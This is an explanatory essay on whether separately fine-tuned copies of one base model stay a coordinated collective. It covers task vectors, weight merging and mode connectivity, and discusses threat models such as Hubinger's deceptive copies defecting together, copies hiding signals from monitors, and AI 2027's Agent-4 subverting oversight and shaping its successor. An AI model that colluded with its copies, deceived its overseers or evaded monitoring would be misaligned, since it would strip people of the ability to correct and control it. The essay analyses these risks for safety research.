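# Do fine-tuned copies of one base model remain a coordinated collective?

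## What are fine-tuned copies, and what would make them a collective?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Developers usually train a model further, or fine-tune it, for a particular job before putting it to use. Fine-tuning the same model separately for different jobs produces a family of models that share an origin but differ from one another. Some accounts of AI risk assume that the many copies of one model would act together with a single set of aims. This assumption is more plausible for identical copies than for copies that have each been fine-tuned differently.

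Suppose a company makes three copies of one model and trains one on programming tasks, one on contracts and case law, and one on transcripts from its support desk. Real products do each of these jobs. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how the code-editor company Cursor built its coding model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose contents anyone can download). Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, made its Tenet model from Kimi K3. According to Intercom's *AI model training and fine-tuning*, all the company's customer-service models are built on open-weight models. Unlike the imagined copies, these three companies' products are not known to share a base model. K2.5 and K3 are different releases, and VentureBeat reported in *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6* that Intercom declined to name the model under Fin Apex.

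### From base model to copies

A network's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns input text into output. Pretraining sets these weights by having the network predict the next piece of text over an enormous collection of writing. The base model is the trained network that all the copies come from.

A model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use. Ten thousand customers can talk to the customer-service copy at once, and each conversation is a separate instance, meaning a run of the same weights on different text. Instances with exactly the same weights are identical copies, even if their prompts and memories differ. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that a person is talking to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. On his view, these conversations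 involve ten thousand such entities, without counting the coding or legal copies.

Fine-tuning trains the base weights further on narrower data or rewards. One method uses examples. The legal copy receives a question with a lawyer's answer, and the training algorithm shifts the weights to make that answer more probable. In the other method, reinforcement learning (RL), the coding copy writes its own program, an automatic test scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers commonly use both, starting with examples. Models fine-tuned separately from the same base are called siblings.

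RL changes far fewer weights than training on examples does. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after each stage. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. RL left 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights unchanged, whereas training on examples left only 6 to 15 per cent. Separate RL runs also tended to change the same weights. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60 per cent of the weights changed in one were also changed in the other, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance.

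The number of weights that fine-tuning leaves unchanged is a poor guide to how much behaviour stays the same. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one of the models in the comparison, kept 86 per cent of its base's weights, even though RL turned it from a plain text predictor into a system that reasons at length through mathematics problems.

All of this so far is full fine-tuning, in which the algorithm is free to alter every weight. It leaves the company with three complete networks to store and run. Hu and colleagues offered a cheaper way in *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes the base and trains a small addition to it. Take one of the network's weight matrices, W₀, with k rows and d columns. After training, the copy uses

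W = W₀ + BA,

where B has k rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is far smaller than k or d. If k and d are both 4,096 and r is 8, the full matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536. Training normally starts with B at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains in restating the method, so the copy begins with exactly its base's behaviour. On GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable values by a factor of 10,000.

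The trained addition is a LoRA adapter. The company can merge it into the base weights, or keep it separate and let a single base in memory serve many adapters. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system built for the second arrangement. By then people had already made hundreds of thousands of adapters. If the company keeps the adapters separate, its three copies are physically one frozen network with three small attachments.

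However the company trains them, a subtraction describes the result. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base.

Adding τ back to the base gives the fine-tuned model again. For a LoRA copy, τ is just the product BA in each adapted matrix and zero elsewhere. The definition also gives the difference between two siblings:

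θ_code − θ_legal = (θ_base + τ_code) − (θ_base + τ_legal) = τ_code − τ_legal.

The base cancels, so whatever separates the siblings' weights lies in their task vectors. Those can carry dispositions as well as skills. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, and saw the share of toxic outputs fall from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent. (Merging, which combines several siblings into one model, in its simplest form adds their task vectors to the base.)

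### Are two siblings the same AI?

People who discuss collusion between AI systems often ask whether two of them are "the same AI". Hebbar (2024), in *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"*, argues that this combines several distinct questions. He asks what the processes behind any two outputs had in common. Five of his answers matter most here.

| What is shared | Meaning | The coding copy and the legal copy |
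|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | Both models descend from one pretraining run | Yes |
| Parameters | Exactly the same weights produced both outputs | No |
| Context | Both outputs respond to the same preceding text | Only if one copy reads the other's conversation |
| Memory | Both processes can use one store of notes | Only if the company connects them to it |
| Reward | Training scored both outputs with one common reward | Not if each copy trained on its own job |

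Siblings share a pretraining run but do not share parameters. Their common origin is hard to erase. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests that look for it in the weights alone. A network's random starting values determine which of its hidden units, its internal computing elements, takes on which role. Fine-tuning adjusts those units but does not normally reorder them. One can therefore pair each unit in one model with the most similar unit in another and check whether the partners sit in the same positions. They tend to in siblings, while in models with separate origins the positions match only by chance. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the tests identified all 69 related pairs. They still worked on Llemma, which had trained on a further 750 billion tokens (fragments of text) after splitting from its base, more than a third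 of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself.

This is evidence only about descent. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random values, even if one was then trained to imitate the other's outputs. Two such models might behave far more alike than the coding copy and the legal copy do.

The other rows of the table depend on what the company does, whether or not the models share weights. Hebbar imagines one model playing a game as a red, a blue and a green player, with a separate reward for each colour. All three players have the same weights, but training gives red no direct reason to help green. He also imagines Claude and GPT, models from rival companies, taking turns in one conversation while training rewards them as a single player. Their weights differ, but the shared reward gives them a strong incentive to work as a team.

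He separates shared context from shared activations, the internal signals that a network computes as it reads. If one model writes some code and later reviews it for security flaws in the same conversation, the review can draw on signals computed during the writing, including any that act as a private cue to let a flaw through. If a new instruction is placed at the very start of the review, the model has to compute those signals again. Sibling copies usually don't share activations at all. The legal copy can read everything the coding copy wrote, but it processes the text with its own weights, so any cue would have to be in the text itself.

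### What a collective would need

Fine-tuned copies need more than a shared base model to be a collective. The phrase "coordinated collective" covers at least four properties, and a group of copies could have any one of them without the others.

Most accounts of risk depend on the copies having shared values. Two copies share values if they favour the same outcomes across many situations. The outcomes need careful description, because some preferences, which philosophers call indexical, refer to whoever holds them. Two identical copies may each prefer "that I be rewarded" and so compete for a single reward, and having the same weights does not remove that conflict.

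A common base also does not guarantee common values. In *The Pando Problem*, Kulveit (2025) points out that the weights behind a polite assistant named Claude could also support a sneaky character he calls Fraud. He thinks that a developer with enough data could probably also recreate a given character fairly faithfully on a different base. If he is right, models don't need a common base to share values.

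A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a model encodes a concept or an input. Two copies share a representation if the same concept produces the same pattern in both, or patterns with a simple translation between them. The coding and legal copies might both encode "breach of contract" just as their base did, but that would not show whether either copy gives any weight to breaches of contract when choosing what to do.

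Mutual legibility is how well one model can interpret and use another's text, choices or internal activity. Almost any two current models can understand each other fairly well in plain English, so siblings have no special advantage there. The advantage claimed for siblings is in exchanging messages that an outsider would miss. Hebbar suggests that models with similar internal ontologies, or ways of categorizing the world, might find it easier to settle on a signal without prior agreement or to hide information in innocent-looking text.

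The last property is the ability to pass on what one copy learns. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, gives the classic description: thousands of identical digital agents study different data and pool the results by averaging their weight changes. If n copies start from weights θ and copy i learns the change Δᵢ, all of them can move to

θ + (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ)/n.

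Every copy then has some of what the others learned, and all the copies are identical again. Hinton contrasts this with a learner that can only imitate another's outputs, as machines built on individual analog hardware would have to, which he calls "a slow and painful process". The company's three copies fall somewhere between these two cases. They no longer return to the same weights after each round of training, so Hinton's argument does not apply to them as it stands. They might still share knowledge through merging, training data that one copy writes for another, or a common store of notes.

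*Cohesion* here means how far a family keeps its shared values, shared representations, mutual legibility and ability to coordinate. These can vary separately. Suppose both sides of a sale hire the company's legal copy, and one instance has instructions to get the lowest price while the other has instructions to get the highest. The two instances have identical weights and can follow each other's arguments as well as any reader could, but they have opposite goals.

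Kulveit doubts that opposition of this sort stays real. He compares it to one person making their hands fence with toothpicks. A true fight is hard because the mind directing each hand knows too much about the other, though a choreographed one is easy. The analogy fits Hebbar's three-coloured player, where one stream of activations serves every side, but it fits the two negotiators less well because they run on separate prompts. Knowing exactly how a buyer's agent reasons does not reveal the top price in its instructions.

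Models can also have one of these properties without another. Two models from rival laboratories may share a value, such as refusing to help with a weapon, without sharing a pretraining run. Fine-tuned copies of the same base model may agree about everything and read each other easily, but if their weights are frozen and they exchange no text, neither will learn what the other has found out.

A family with all four properties would still need an opportunity to coordinate, meaning a situation in which one copy's actions can help or hinder another. Three copies on different customers' isolated servers have little opportunity, although they might still make the same choice without any contact. A company creates an opportunity when it has one copy check another's code for sabotage. The copies would also need a motive, meaning that each does better by its own preferences if it plays its part.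 Shared values can provide a motive, and so can a bargain between copies that want different things. Accounts of risk in which copies collude against their overseers depend on both opportunity and motive. Hebbar gives two separate reasons why common training history matters. Similar goals might make models more inclined to coordinate, and similar ontologies might make coordination easier.

Motive may also depend on what a copy takes itself to be. A comment under Hebbar's post proposes "revealed identity" as a further sense of sameness, meaning whether an AI in practice cooperates with another roughly as it would with itself, which weights do not determine. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI systems model themselves, lists things a model might identify with, including its weights, its persona, the single conversation, the succession of related models, and all the instances running at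 once. In its experiments, telling a model to adopt a different one of these identities could change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. Two siblings might therefore treat each other as strangers under one prompt and as parts of a single self under another, even if their task vectors stayed the same.

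## Why do some threat models expect copies to act together?

In AI safety, a threat model is an account of how a system could cause harm. In several threat models, large numbers of AI systems turn on people at the same time, and a common reason for expecting this is that the systems would be copies, or near copies, of one another. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, set out the reasoning in 2020. He asked how similar future advanced AI systems would be to each other, especially in alignment, meaning whether a system is really trying to do what its developers and users want.

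### From cheap copies to simultaneous defection

Hubinger argued that because training an advanced model takes far more computing power than running it, a developer that has paid for the training can afford to run a great many copies. He expected new services to come mostly from fine-tuning, since training a new system for each application would cost much more. Other organisations would compare the same costs and buy or license the first system. A few would build their own, for instance a government that did not want to depend on another country's AI. But a failed training run is expensive, so the cautious choice would be to copy the method that had already worked.

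He expected the similarity to last because developers would use the first advanced systems to help build the next ones, or would fine-tune the old system into the new one. Either way, the alignment of the first would tend to carry over. Smaller and more reckless organisations would eventually be able to match the first system, but by then the best systems would be far ahead of it, so he didn't think these latecomers would pose an existential risk.

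If Hubinger was right, nearly all AI systems would probably be aligned to about the same degree, or nearly all would be misaligned. They would also cooperate easily, because they would have very similar structures and perhaps almost the same weights. Hubinger considered this partly good news, because it made disasters caused by failed bargaining between AI systems less likely.

A deceptively aligned model has goals of its own and behaves well during training because good behaviour gets it deployed. Hubinger doubted that such models would give people a warning shot, an incident in which one does real but limited harm and so alerts everyone to the danger. A lone deceptive model that is unsure of its strength has reasons to act too early, because its developers may replace it with a model that has different goals, or another deceptive model may move first. These risks matter much less if all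 the deceptive models share a goal, since whichever model replaces it or moves first will pursue that goal too. They can all wait for the best moment and then defect together, which would be much harder to recover from than a single failure. Developers therefore could not count on correcting mistakes after deployment, and the first advanced system would have to be aligned from the start.

### Does fine-tuning change what a model wants?

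Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, replied that it makes little sense to call AI systems homogeneous without saying what they have in common. He expected them to share algorithms but differ in fine-tuning data. Hubinger's points about cost supported the expectation of shared algorithms, but Shah thought alignment depended heavily on fine-tuning, which would vary with the task. He gave the example of GPT-3, which developers were already fine-tuning for different tasks. He still expected most systems to end up similarly aligned, but because people would put effort into aligning each one.

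Hubinger answered by distinguishing two uses of further training. The first makes a system general, and he expected it to be much the same everywhere. The second directs the system to a particular task. Once a system can do all the tasks its users need, a prompt or a little fine-tuning is enough to do this, and he did not expect it to change the system's alignment. The system would either keep caring about something other than its users' tasks or really try to do whatever task it receives. On this view, the coding and legal copies from the earlier example are the same agent doing different tasks.

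Shah asked whether this was true of GPT-3 and, if not, what would have to change. Hubinger said that the systems he had in mind were probably each "a relatively coherent mesa-optimizer", though he felt pretty uncertain about it. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach some objective, which may differ from the one it was trained on. Shah doubted that training would produce such systems, and most of their disagreement about fine-tuning comes from this. If a model has one goal and a set of skills that serve it, narrow training can improve a skill without changing the goal. If a model is closer to a large collection of learned habits, a few weeks of training on support-desk transcripts may change some habits and not others, and there is no single goal for the copies to inherit.

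Kulveit's example of one set of weights that could support both Claude and Fraud suggests an intermediate view, in which fine-tuning might mostly select among characters the base model can already produce. "Locating" would then describe fine-tuning fairly, but alignment could still change because fine-tuning would locate a character along with the task.

Another commenter thought that fine-tuning could turn a system into more or less a different model. A third asked why a competitor wouldn't do less alignment work if that work didn't improve everyday performance. The result would be the mixture of aligned and misaligned systems that Hubinger had ruled out. Hubinger replied that anyone building an AI system would want it aligned, and that copying the existing method would be the easiest way to align it.

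Shah also asked why misaligned systems should share the *same* wrong goal. Hubinger said that exact copies would trivially share a goal, that a deceptive system could pass its goal on while helping to build its successor, and that fine-tuning would mostly preserve a goal the model already had. Even without a common base, he expected the same training process to produce similar goals, because it would favour the stand-ins for the intended goal that were simplest or fastest to compute.

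Research on large networks gives that last expectation some support. Statisticians split a model's expected squared error into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise.

Variance measures how much the predictions of individual models, each trained on a different sample of the data, differ from their average. In classical theory, it grows with model size. Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that in neural networks it rises and then falls as size increases, so very large networks trained in the same way make increasingly similar predictions. But in these studies the samples come from one source and every model learns the same task. The coding copy and the legal copy learn from different material for different purposes, so low variance is not evidence that they will stay alike.

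### Would similar systems have reason to cooperate?

Shah doubted that similarity makes cooperation easy, because humans are structurally very similar to one another and still fight and fail to reach bargains that would benefit everyone. Even identical systems could come into conflict if they had indexical preferences, such as each wanting resources for itself.

Hubinger accepted that AI systems would have indexical preferences, at least when they served people who had them, but he expected the systems to be far more alike than people are. He worried most about bargaining between aligned and misaligned systems, but he had already argued that the two would not coexist. That left groups of people bargaining through loyal assistants, which he considered less dangerous because he didn't expect people to carry out crazy threats as readily as a misaligned AI might. He also thought that copies with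 highly indexical goals would still cooperate fairly well.

This answer understates how much the objection weakens the case for patient deception. A copy whose only goal is indexical, such as "that I be rewarded", loses everything it cares about when its successor takes over, so it has the same reason to act early as a lone deceiver. Waiting makes sense only for copies that want the same state of the world, whoever brings it about. Copies with rival indexical goals could still agree to divide the gains from a joint defection, but they would need some assurance that the others would keep to the agreement once people could no longer intervene.

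A common base might help with that assurance. One commenter suggested that agents with similar architectures could find it easier to verify things about one another, which would make both their promises and their threats more credible. That could reduce conflict or increase it. Agents from one base might also start with similar ideas of a fair bargain. But developers may then tune each system to represent a different client, as when two parties to a sale each adapt the same legal model, and the commenter had little idea how much that tuning would make the systems differ.

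Shah also disputed how much a shared goal would reduce the chance of a warning shot. He said one could happen if an AI was too incompetent to hide what it was doing, tried a deceptive plan and got caught, gambled because it was about to be replaced, or was exposed by a person or another AI. He argued that similarity between AIs mattered only for exposure by another AI. Hubinger thought it also mattered in two of the other cases, because a coordinated defection would be harder to bungle and a deceptive AI would have less to fear from a replacement that was deceptive in the same way.

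Another commenter defended Hubinger with the example of a mutiny, in which sailors who keep quiet and judge their chances well give the captain no failed first attempt to learn from. Shah agreed about attempts to take over the world but not about lesser harms, since a system can deceive people for many smaller prizes. His rough estimates assumed that progress was gradual and that developers had not solved the problem by the time systems could cause each kind of harm. He gave a 90 per cent chance to deception on the scale of embezzlement, 60 per cent to major damage that would be huge news, and 20 per cent to a failed attempt at taking over the world.

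### Can every copy receive what one copy learns?

Copies could also act as a unit by pooling what they know, whatever they happen to want. In April 2024 devrandom published *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* on the forum LessWrong. A compute overhang exists when there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software. The post's estimate used Meta's Llama 3 70B, which the company trained on about 24,000 graphics processors. One such processor can generate around 2,000 tokens a second. At 40 tokens a second for each instance, the training cluster could run

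(2,000 ÷ 40) × 24,000 = 1,200,000

instances at once. If the same ratio held for a model at human level, its developer would have over a million of them as soon as training finished. Devrandom expected them to collaborate better than people do because their weights would be identical. Developers could apply any fine-tune to every member, and every member could understand text that another had written.

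One commenter objected that this works only if the effects of separate fine-tunes can be added together in one model. Training on one task tends to degrade performance on others, so a developer probably could not merge a million independently fine-tuned models into one model of the same size that was as good as each of them at its own task. The commenter also doubted the point about text, because even the same programmer can fail to understand in the morning the code they wrote the night before, having lost the context.

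Another commenter replied that developers combine fine-tunes every day. A fine-tune is just a batch of data and an update to the weights, and training on many processors at once means calculating many such updates and sharing them. The processors don't have to stay synchronized, and many can work from slightly outdated weights. People still talk about "an" AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, when they mean something more like 512 instances whose updates the system keeps combining. For this commenter, the remaining question was how much delays in sharing updates reduce efficiency.

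Processors in one training run draw their batches from the same mixture of data, but the objector used "task" to mean training on a particular kind of data. For example, one model might train only on GenBank, a 20-terabyte database of genetic sequences, while another of the same size also trains on 14 terabytes of computer code. The objector expected the first model to predict genetic sequences better, which would give developers a reason to specialise their models, and their weights would then differ. The replier doubted that specialists would win, but conceded that a protein-only model and a Python-only model might not be able to share updates with each other, though each could still share them with copies of its own kind.

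That concession comes close to settling the matter, because the two commenters were describing different training regimes. Let n copies start from weights θ₀, and let gᵢ(θ) be the gradient for copy i, the direction in which its error rises fastest from the weights θ. With step size η, one step takes copy i to θ₀ − ηgᵢ(θ₀). Averaging the copies, as in Hinton's description, then gives

θ₀ − (η/n)[g₁(θ₀) + … + gₙ(θ₀)],

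which is exactly the step that one model would take on all the data together, if each copy's batch is the same size. Nothing is lost. If the copies carry on without averaging, each takes its second step from its own new position and calculates a gradient that no other copy would have found there. After thousands of steps the average may be far from anything that joint training would have produced.

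A model with a single weight, θ, shows the difference between averaging copies throughout training and averaging them only at the end. Let the legal task's error be ½(θ − 2)², which is lowest at θ = 2, and the coding task's error be (9/2)θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. Copies that average after every small step settle at 0.2, where the gradients of the two errors cancel. Copies that train separately finish at 2 and 0, and their average is 1. The coding error there is 4.5, which is 25 times its value at 0.2. Real networks have billions of weights, and averaging often harms them much less than this, for reasons related to the copies' common starting point.

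The replier pictures a deployed system with frequent synchronisation. Millions of instances do their ordinary work and send a few kilobytes of text to a central cluster whenever they meet something new or difficult. The cluster trains on these examples and sends back small updates, so hardly any instance is more than a few hours behind. Another comment in the thread describes a simpler arrangement. An instance that searches one part of a problem and finds nothing can say so in a few words, and the cluster doesn't need to train on that report. One fine-tune an hour, copied to every instance, might be enough.

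Both proposals keep the copies together by preventing siblings from forming. In one forecast, copies of a hypothetical 2030 model gain 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning in a day because they have identical weights. A reader asked whether a copy that had learned something would, by definition, have different weights from one that hadn't. Its weights would differ until the copies were next synchronised.

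Some readers of *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* doubted that sameness was much of an advantage. One pointed out that people gain from their differences, and that a million identical twins might all have the same blind spots. Another argued that large groups of AI systems would resemble human organisations, which do far more work than one person without being much smarter.

### How later scenarios handle coordination

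In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumed that AI systems would coordinate. He supposed that someone builds a human-level system around 2036, and estimated that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to something like 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He asked readers to grant that, "for some weird reason", these systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and argued that they could succeed without being cleverer than people. He expected them to mostly behave well until they saw a real chance to team up, much as a discontented population avoids local revolts that are bound to fail.

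This argument depends little on the systems sharing a base model. Karnofsky thought AI systems might coordinate across companies and countries, and he rejected the idea that many competing owners would keep one another's AI in check. He held that if the systems' goals differ from ours and they are willing to work together, their total number and resources are what matter. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* explicitly includes failed oversight as a step in its summary of the argument, in which people are unable to oversee the copies and the copies conspire.

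*Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects to the premise that copies would act together. Bribing officials, deploying robots and securing servers in one campaign seems to require a central body that maintains an accurate, current model of the world and uses it to plan for everyone, and identical weights do not provide one. Two instances in different conversations need a communication channel or shared notes to follow a plan that depends on the day's events. Without either, they can at most reason alike from what they both already know.

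*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about successive generations of AI at a fictional company, OpenBrain, comes closer to describing how such a body might arise. One generation, Agent-4, is misaligned but pretends to comply. By then, OpenBrain is in effect a corporation of AIs with a shrinking number of sidelined managers, and Agent-4 subverts their oversight while preparing to shape its successor, Agent-5. This is one of Hubinger's routes to a shared goal, in which a deceptive system passes on its aims by helping to build the next one. This route could work even if fine-tuning changes a model's values, because the system doing the training would choose the new values.

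1a3orn and Ryan Greenblatt discussed whether the scenario's Agent-4 would really be one thing. 1a3orn expected more separation between models, even if they could keep learning after deployment, because developers might add skills in layers, as programmers stack software components on a common foundation. The result would not quite be a single model. Greenblatt largely agreed about the layers and expected teams and projects to have their own memories. But he guessed that the most competitive arrangement would also include a large, mostly shared base of memories and skills from training and many less sensitive uses. He thought models with this base might count as the same model in that sense, and could certainly agree on a detailed plan in advance.

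Greenblatt also expected the models to synchronise often. He thought most of the company's productive models might share what they had learned every month or every few weeks, even before AI had fully automated its research. Once Agent-4 was doing nearly all the work, how the models shared their learning might depend on what Agent-4 decided and what suited its plans. He added that older versions with different memories could matter, as could keeping models deliberately diverse for safety, and that people would want to decode the shared memory.

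1a3orn replied that many arrangements were possible and that some kinds of syncing might not preserve goals or coordination. Much would depend on whether intelligence needs competition to stay effective, as companies need markets. If it does, there would be pressure against merging everything into one memory, because merging would remove useful variety. Otherwise, the pressure would favor merging. 1a3orn suspected that people's opinions rested more on general convictions like these than on any detailed comparison of costs. Another participant thought the question about competition was irrelevant, since long-term memory is useful for any task with a long history. That is a good reason to give each copy a memory, but a weaker one for having all the copies share it.

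### Premises that evidence can test

Experiments on fine-tuned models cannot show whether a few base models will dominate, because that depends on the market. They can test most of the other assumptions in these arguments, and different conclusions depend on different assumptions.

| Premise | What fails if the premise is false |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for a job leaves a model's values largely alone | Siblings need not be aligned or misaligned together. Some might expose others, and aligning the first system would settle less about later ones |
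| Siblings want the same state of the world, not rival rewards for themselves | A deceptive copy loses its reason to wait calmly for a successor, and a joint defection needs a bargain that the copies can trust |
| Developers can combine what siblings learn during long separate training | Specialists cannot pool their skills through their weights, though identical copies still can |
| Siblings interpret one another better than outsiders can | Secret coordination loses the advantage claimed for a common base, and siblings must use messages that a monitor has a fair chance of understanding |
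| Siblings can settle on the same action without communicating | Simultaneous defection requires a channel or a plan made in advance, which overseers can look for |

These premises can fail separately. If merging ruined specialised skills, the case for a collective that learns as one would be much weaker, but copies with common values could still collude by exchanging text. If fine-tuning made the copies' values diverge widely, the correlated alignment Hubinger describes would no longer hold, but copies with different goals might still agree to work together against their overseers. In Greenblatt's scenario, copies whose weights had drifted well apart could follow a plan kept in a shared memory store, provided they still wanted to carry it out.

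## Why can the weights of separately trained copies be combined?

In the one-weight example above, two copies were trained separately for different jobs, and their average did neither job well. Averaging real networks often works much better, provided they have enough training in common. It usually works poorly for networks trained separately from the start, even if each does the same task very well.

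### Why unrelated networks do not average

Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even when both networks compute the same function. In a small network with two hidden units, each unit multiplies the input x by its own weight and replaces a negative result with zero, and the network outputs the sum of the two results. With weights 1 and −1, the output is |x|, the absolute value of x. Swapping the weights to −1 and 1 leaves the output unchanged, because the same two results are added in a different order. Averaging the weights of these two networks gives 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

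Large networks have thousands of units in a layer, and networks trained without a shared base assign the same roles to different units, so averaging their weights blends units that do unrelated work. Some researchers conjecture that any two trained networks could be aligned by reordering the units of one. Wortsman, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *lo-fi*, reported progress towards confirming this, but the averages made that way had not yet been more accurate than the original networks. Fine-tuned copies of one base avoid the problem because fine-tuning normally leaves each unit in the position it had in the base, which is also why the tests of common descent described earlier work.

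The standard way to check whether two sets of weights can be averaged is to look at the whole straight line between them. Let L(θ) be the loss, a measure of a network's error on some data, and let

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

for α between 0 and 1. The average is the point where α = ½. The height of the loss barrier is the largest value, anywhere on the line, of

L(θ(α)) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)].

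Moving in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's, the barrier is how far the loss rises above a straight line drawn between the two networks' losses. If the barrier is about zero, the networks are linearly mode connected, where a "mode" is a low-loss solution. Researchers often picture loss as height in a landscape and call a region a basin if the loss stays low along the straight lines between its solutions.

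Averaging two copies can lose specialised skill even when there is no barrier between them. In the one-weight example, the coding error is 18 for the legal copy, 0 for the coding copy and 4.5 for their average. There is no barrier because the average's error is below 9, the midpoint of the two copies' errors, but the average is still far worse at coding than the coding copy. Linear connectivity means that the average still works as a network, but it does not determine how much specialised skill the average keeps.

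### How much training must two copies share?

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested how long a network must train before copies of it can be connected. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different random ordering and distortion of the same images. Then they measured the error at 30 points on the line between the two copies' final weights, and counted a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier.

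When the copies were split at the very start, with identical random weights, only those of the smallest network stayed connected. In the other networks, blending the two copies' weights raised error to the level of random guessing. So it isn't enough for every unit to begin in the same position, but a fairly short period of shared training was enough. ResNet-20, a small network, needed about 3 per cent of its training run, and the larger ResNet-50 needed 20 per cent. For two of the smaller networks, the result was the same when the copies had a full-length training run after the split, so they were not staying connected just because they had less time to separate.

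In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took a ResNet-50 trained to classify photographs and fine-tuned copies of it on chest X-rays, photographs of objects, clip art or quick sketches. They found no barrier between two copies fine-tuned on the same material, meaning that performance did not drop along the straight line between their weights. Networks trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, even when they started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned copies were also closer together. On clip art, the distance between their weights was 178, compared with 822 for networks trained from scratch, but on X-rays the difference was smaller, at 200 compared with 255.

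In their appendix, Neyshabur and colleagues report a result closer to the case of the coding and legal copies. They interpolated between networks fine-tuned on different kinds of picture, such as photographs and sketches, and accuracy rose in the middle of the line between them. They took this as a sign that all the fine-tuned networks shared one basin. But all the picture sets used the same 345 categories, such as bracelet and bird, so the networks' tasks had more in common than contract law and programming do.

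### What model soups and lo-fi added

If siblings share a basin, a developer who fine-tunes a model many times can average the weights of the resulting models instead of keeping only the best one. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues tried this in *Model soups* (2022) with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. They fine-tuned it 72 times on ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, with different learning rates and other settings. The best single model classified 80.38 per cent of the test images correctly. The average of all 72 was slightly worse, at 79.97 per cent, but a "greedy soup" of five models reached 81.03 per cent. To make it, they started with the best model and tried adding the others one at a time, keeping each only if the average did at least as well on held-out images.

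The method also worked on a much larger vision model, where a greedy soup of 14 out of 58 fine-tuned copies reached 90.94 per cent, a record at the time. The gains on text were smaller. With BERT, an early language model from Google, the soup beat the best single model on two of four tasks and equalled it on the other two.

Wortsman and colleagues also compared the directions in which pairs of models had moved from the base (their task vectors). Averaging tended to help more when the two directions were closer to a right angle, so some divergence was useful. But high learning rates sometimes moved models so far from the base that a barrier appeared between them, and the greedy procedure then left them out.

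In the lo-fi experiments, Wortsman and colleagues used the same idea to avoid exchanging gradients at every step. They had four machines fine-tune copies of an image classifier without communicating, then averaged the weights once at the end. The averaged model scored 86.00 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 85.96 per cent for the ordinary method with the same total amount of data. One of the four separate models scored 85.66 per cent. The method also roughly matched ordinary training for language models with 125 million and 1.3 billion weights, fine-tuned on web text.

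Accuracy fell slightly, to 85.73 per cent, with 16 independent groups of processors instead of four. More importantly, every machine in these experiments drew its examples from the same source, which Wortsman and colleagues describe as the easier setting. Lo-fi shows that copies learning the same task can train without communicating for a whole fine-tuning run, but it does not test copies learning different tasks.

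### Are there many specialists close to the base?

Averaging is more likely to work if fine-tuning doesn't have to move far, and recent work suggests that in large models it doesn't. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, looked for specialists near a base model without any training at all. They added small random numbers to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and tested the altered versions. They defined the solution density as

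δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where s is the score on a task, ε is the random change and m is the required improvement. In other words, δ(m) is the chance that a blind guess near the base improves the score by at least m.

The chance that an altered version improved on the base model was tiny in small models and grew steadily with size. The improved versions were mostly specialists. When Gan and Isola tested 500 altered versions on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, a change that helped with one task tended to hurt others. The larger the model, the less a version's rank on one task matched its rank on another. A large base model therefore seems to have many different specialists very close to its own weights, and ordinary fine-tuning may often only need to move the weights towards one of them.

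Some of these specialists have gained less skill than the name suggests. Selecting and combining altered versions of a 3-billion-weight model substantially raised its score on grade-school mathematics problems, to 86.7 per cent. Of that score, 19.0 percentage points came from fixing the format of answers that the base model had already got right, and 12.3 points came from problems that it had got wrong.

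Gan and Isola had the 50 best specialists vote on each answer instead of averaging their weights. Averaging 50 independent random changes would produce a change only about a seventh as long as each one, so most of what distinguished each specialist might cancel out. They also showed that the specialists could be consolidated by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of others. On the same kind of problem, a 1.5-billion-weight model scored 58.8 per cent, the 50 voters 76.4 per cent, and a single model trained on the voters' answers 74.9 per cent.

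### Do copies that are close together behave alike?

Copies that stay close to a common base can still behave differently, even when they learn the same task from the same data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small output layer added to BERT. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of models gave the same answer 93.1 per cent of the time on average.

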